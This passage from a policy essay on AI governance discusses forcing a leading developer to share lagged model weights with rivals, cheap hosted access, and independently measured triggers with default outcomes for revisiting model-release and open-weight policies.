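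**Weight-sharing with rivals** would limit how far ahead one company could get. Forethought's note on a single Western project suggests requiring the leader to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of its best model. Rivals would then have models about a year behind the leader's if its effective computing power grew tenfold each year, or about six months behind if it grew a hundredfold each year.

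Sharing model weights partly enforces itself, because rivals that receive each generation of models stay strong enough to insist on the next one. The rivals need enough chips to use the weights, every buyer has to protect its copy from theft, and someone outside the leading company has to check how it trained its models. The note also suggests cheap hosted access to models that are nearly as good as the best, which avoids the extra copies but lets the leader cut off its customers. Both measures would work better against a dominant company than against a government that could take over all the companies at once.

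**Triggers** are events that force a new decision. Commey suggests reviewing a release policy when someone publishes new foreign weights, the cost of running models falls sharply, users remove safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised. He would also make the end of a defender-first window depend on results, such as tested patches and coverage of open-source software. Anthropic made general release of Mythos-class models conditional on better safeguards, not on how many flaws maintainers had fixed. That condition made sense for a hosted model, whose safeguards stay in place, but it would be a bad one for publishing weights, because users could remove the safeguards while the flaws remained.

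A trigger is credible only if somebody independent measures the event and a default takes effect if nobody makes a decision. Without a default, officials can hold a review and leave everything as it was. For most models, the restriction could lapse after 90 days without a decision. For a model with dangerous biological abilities, wider hosted access would be a safer default, because a later review could reverse it.
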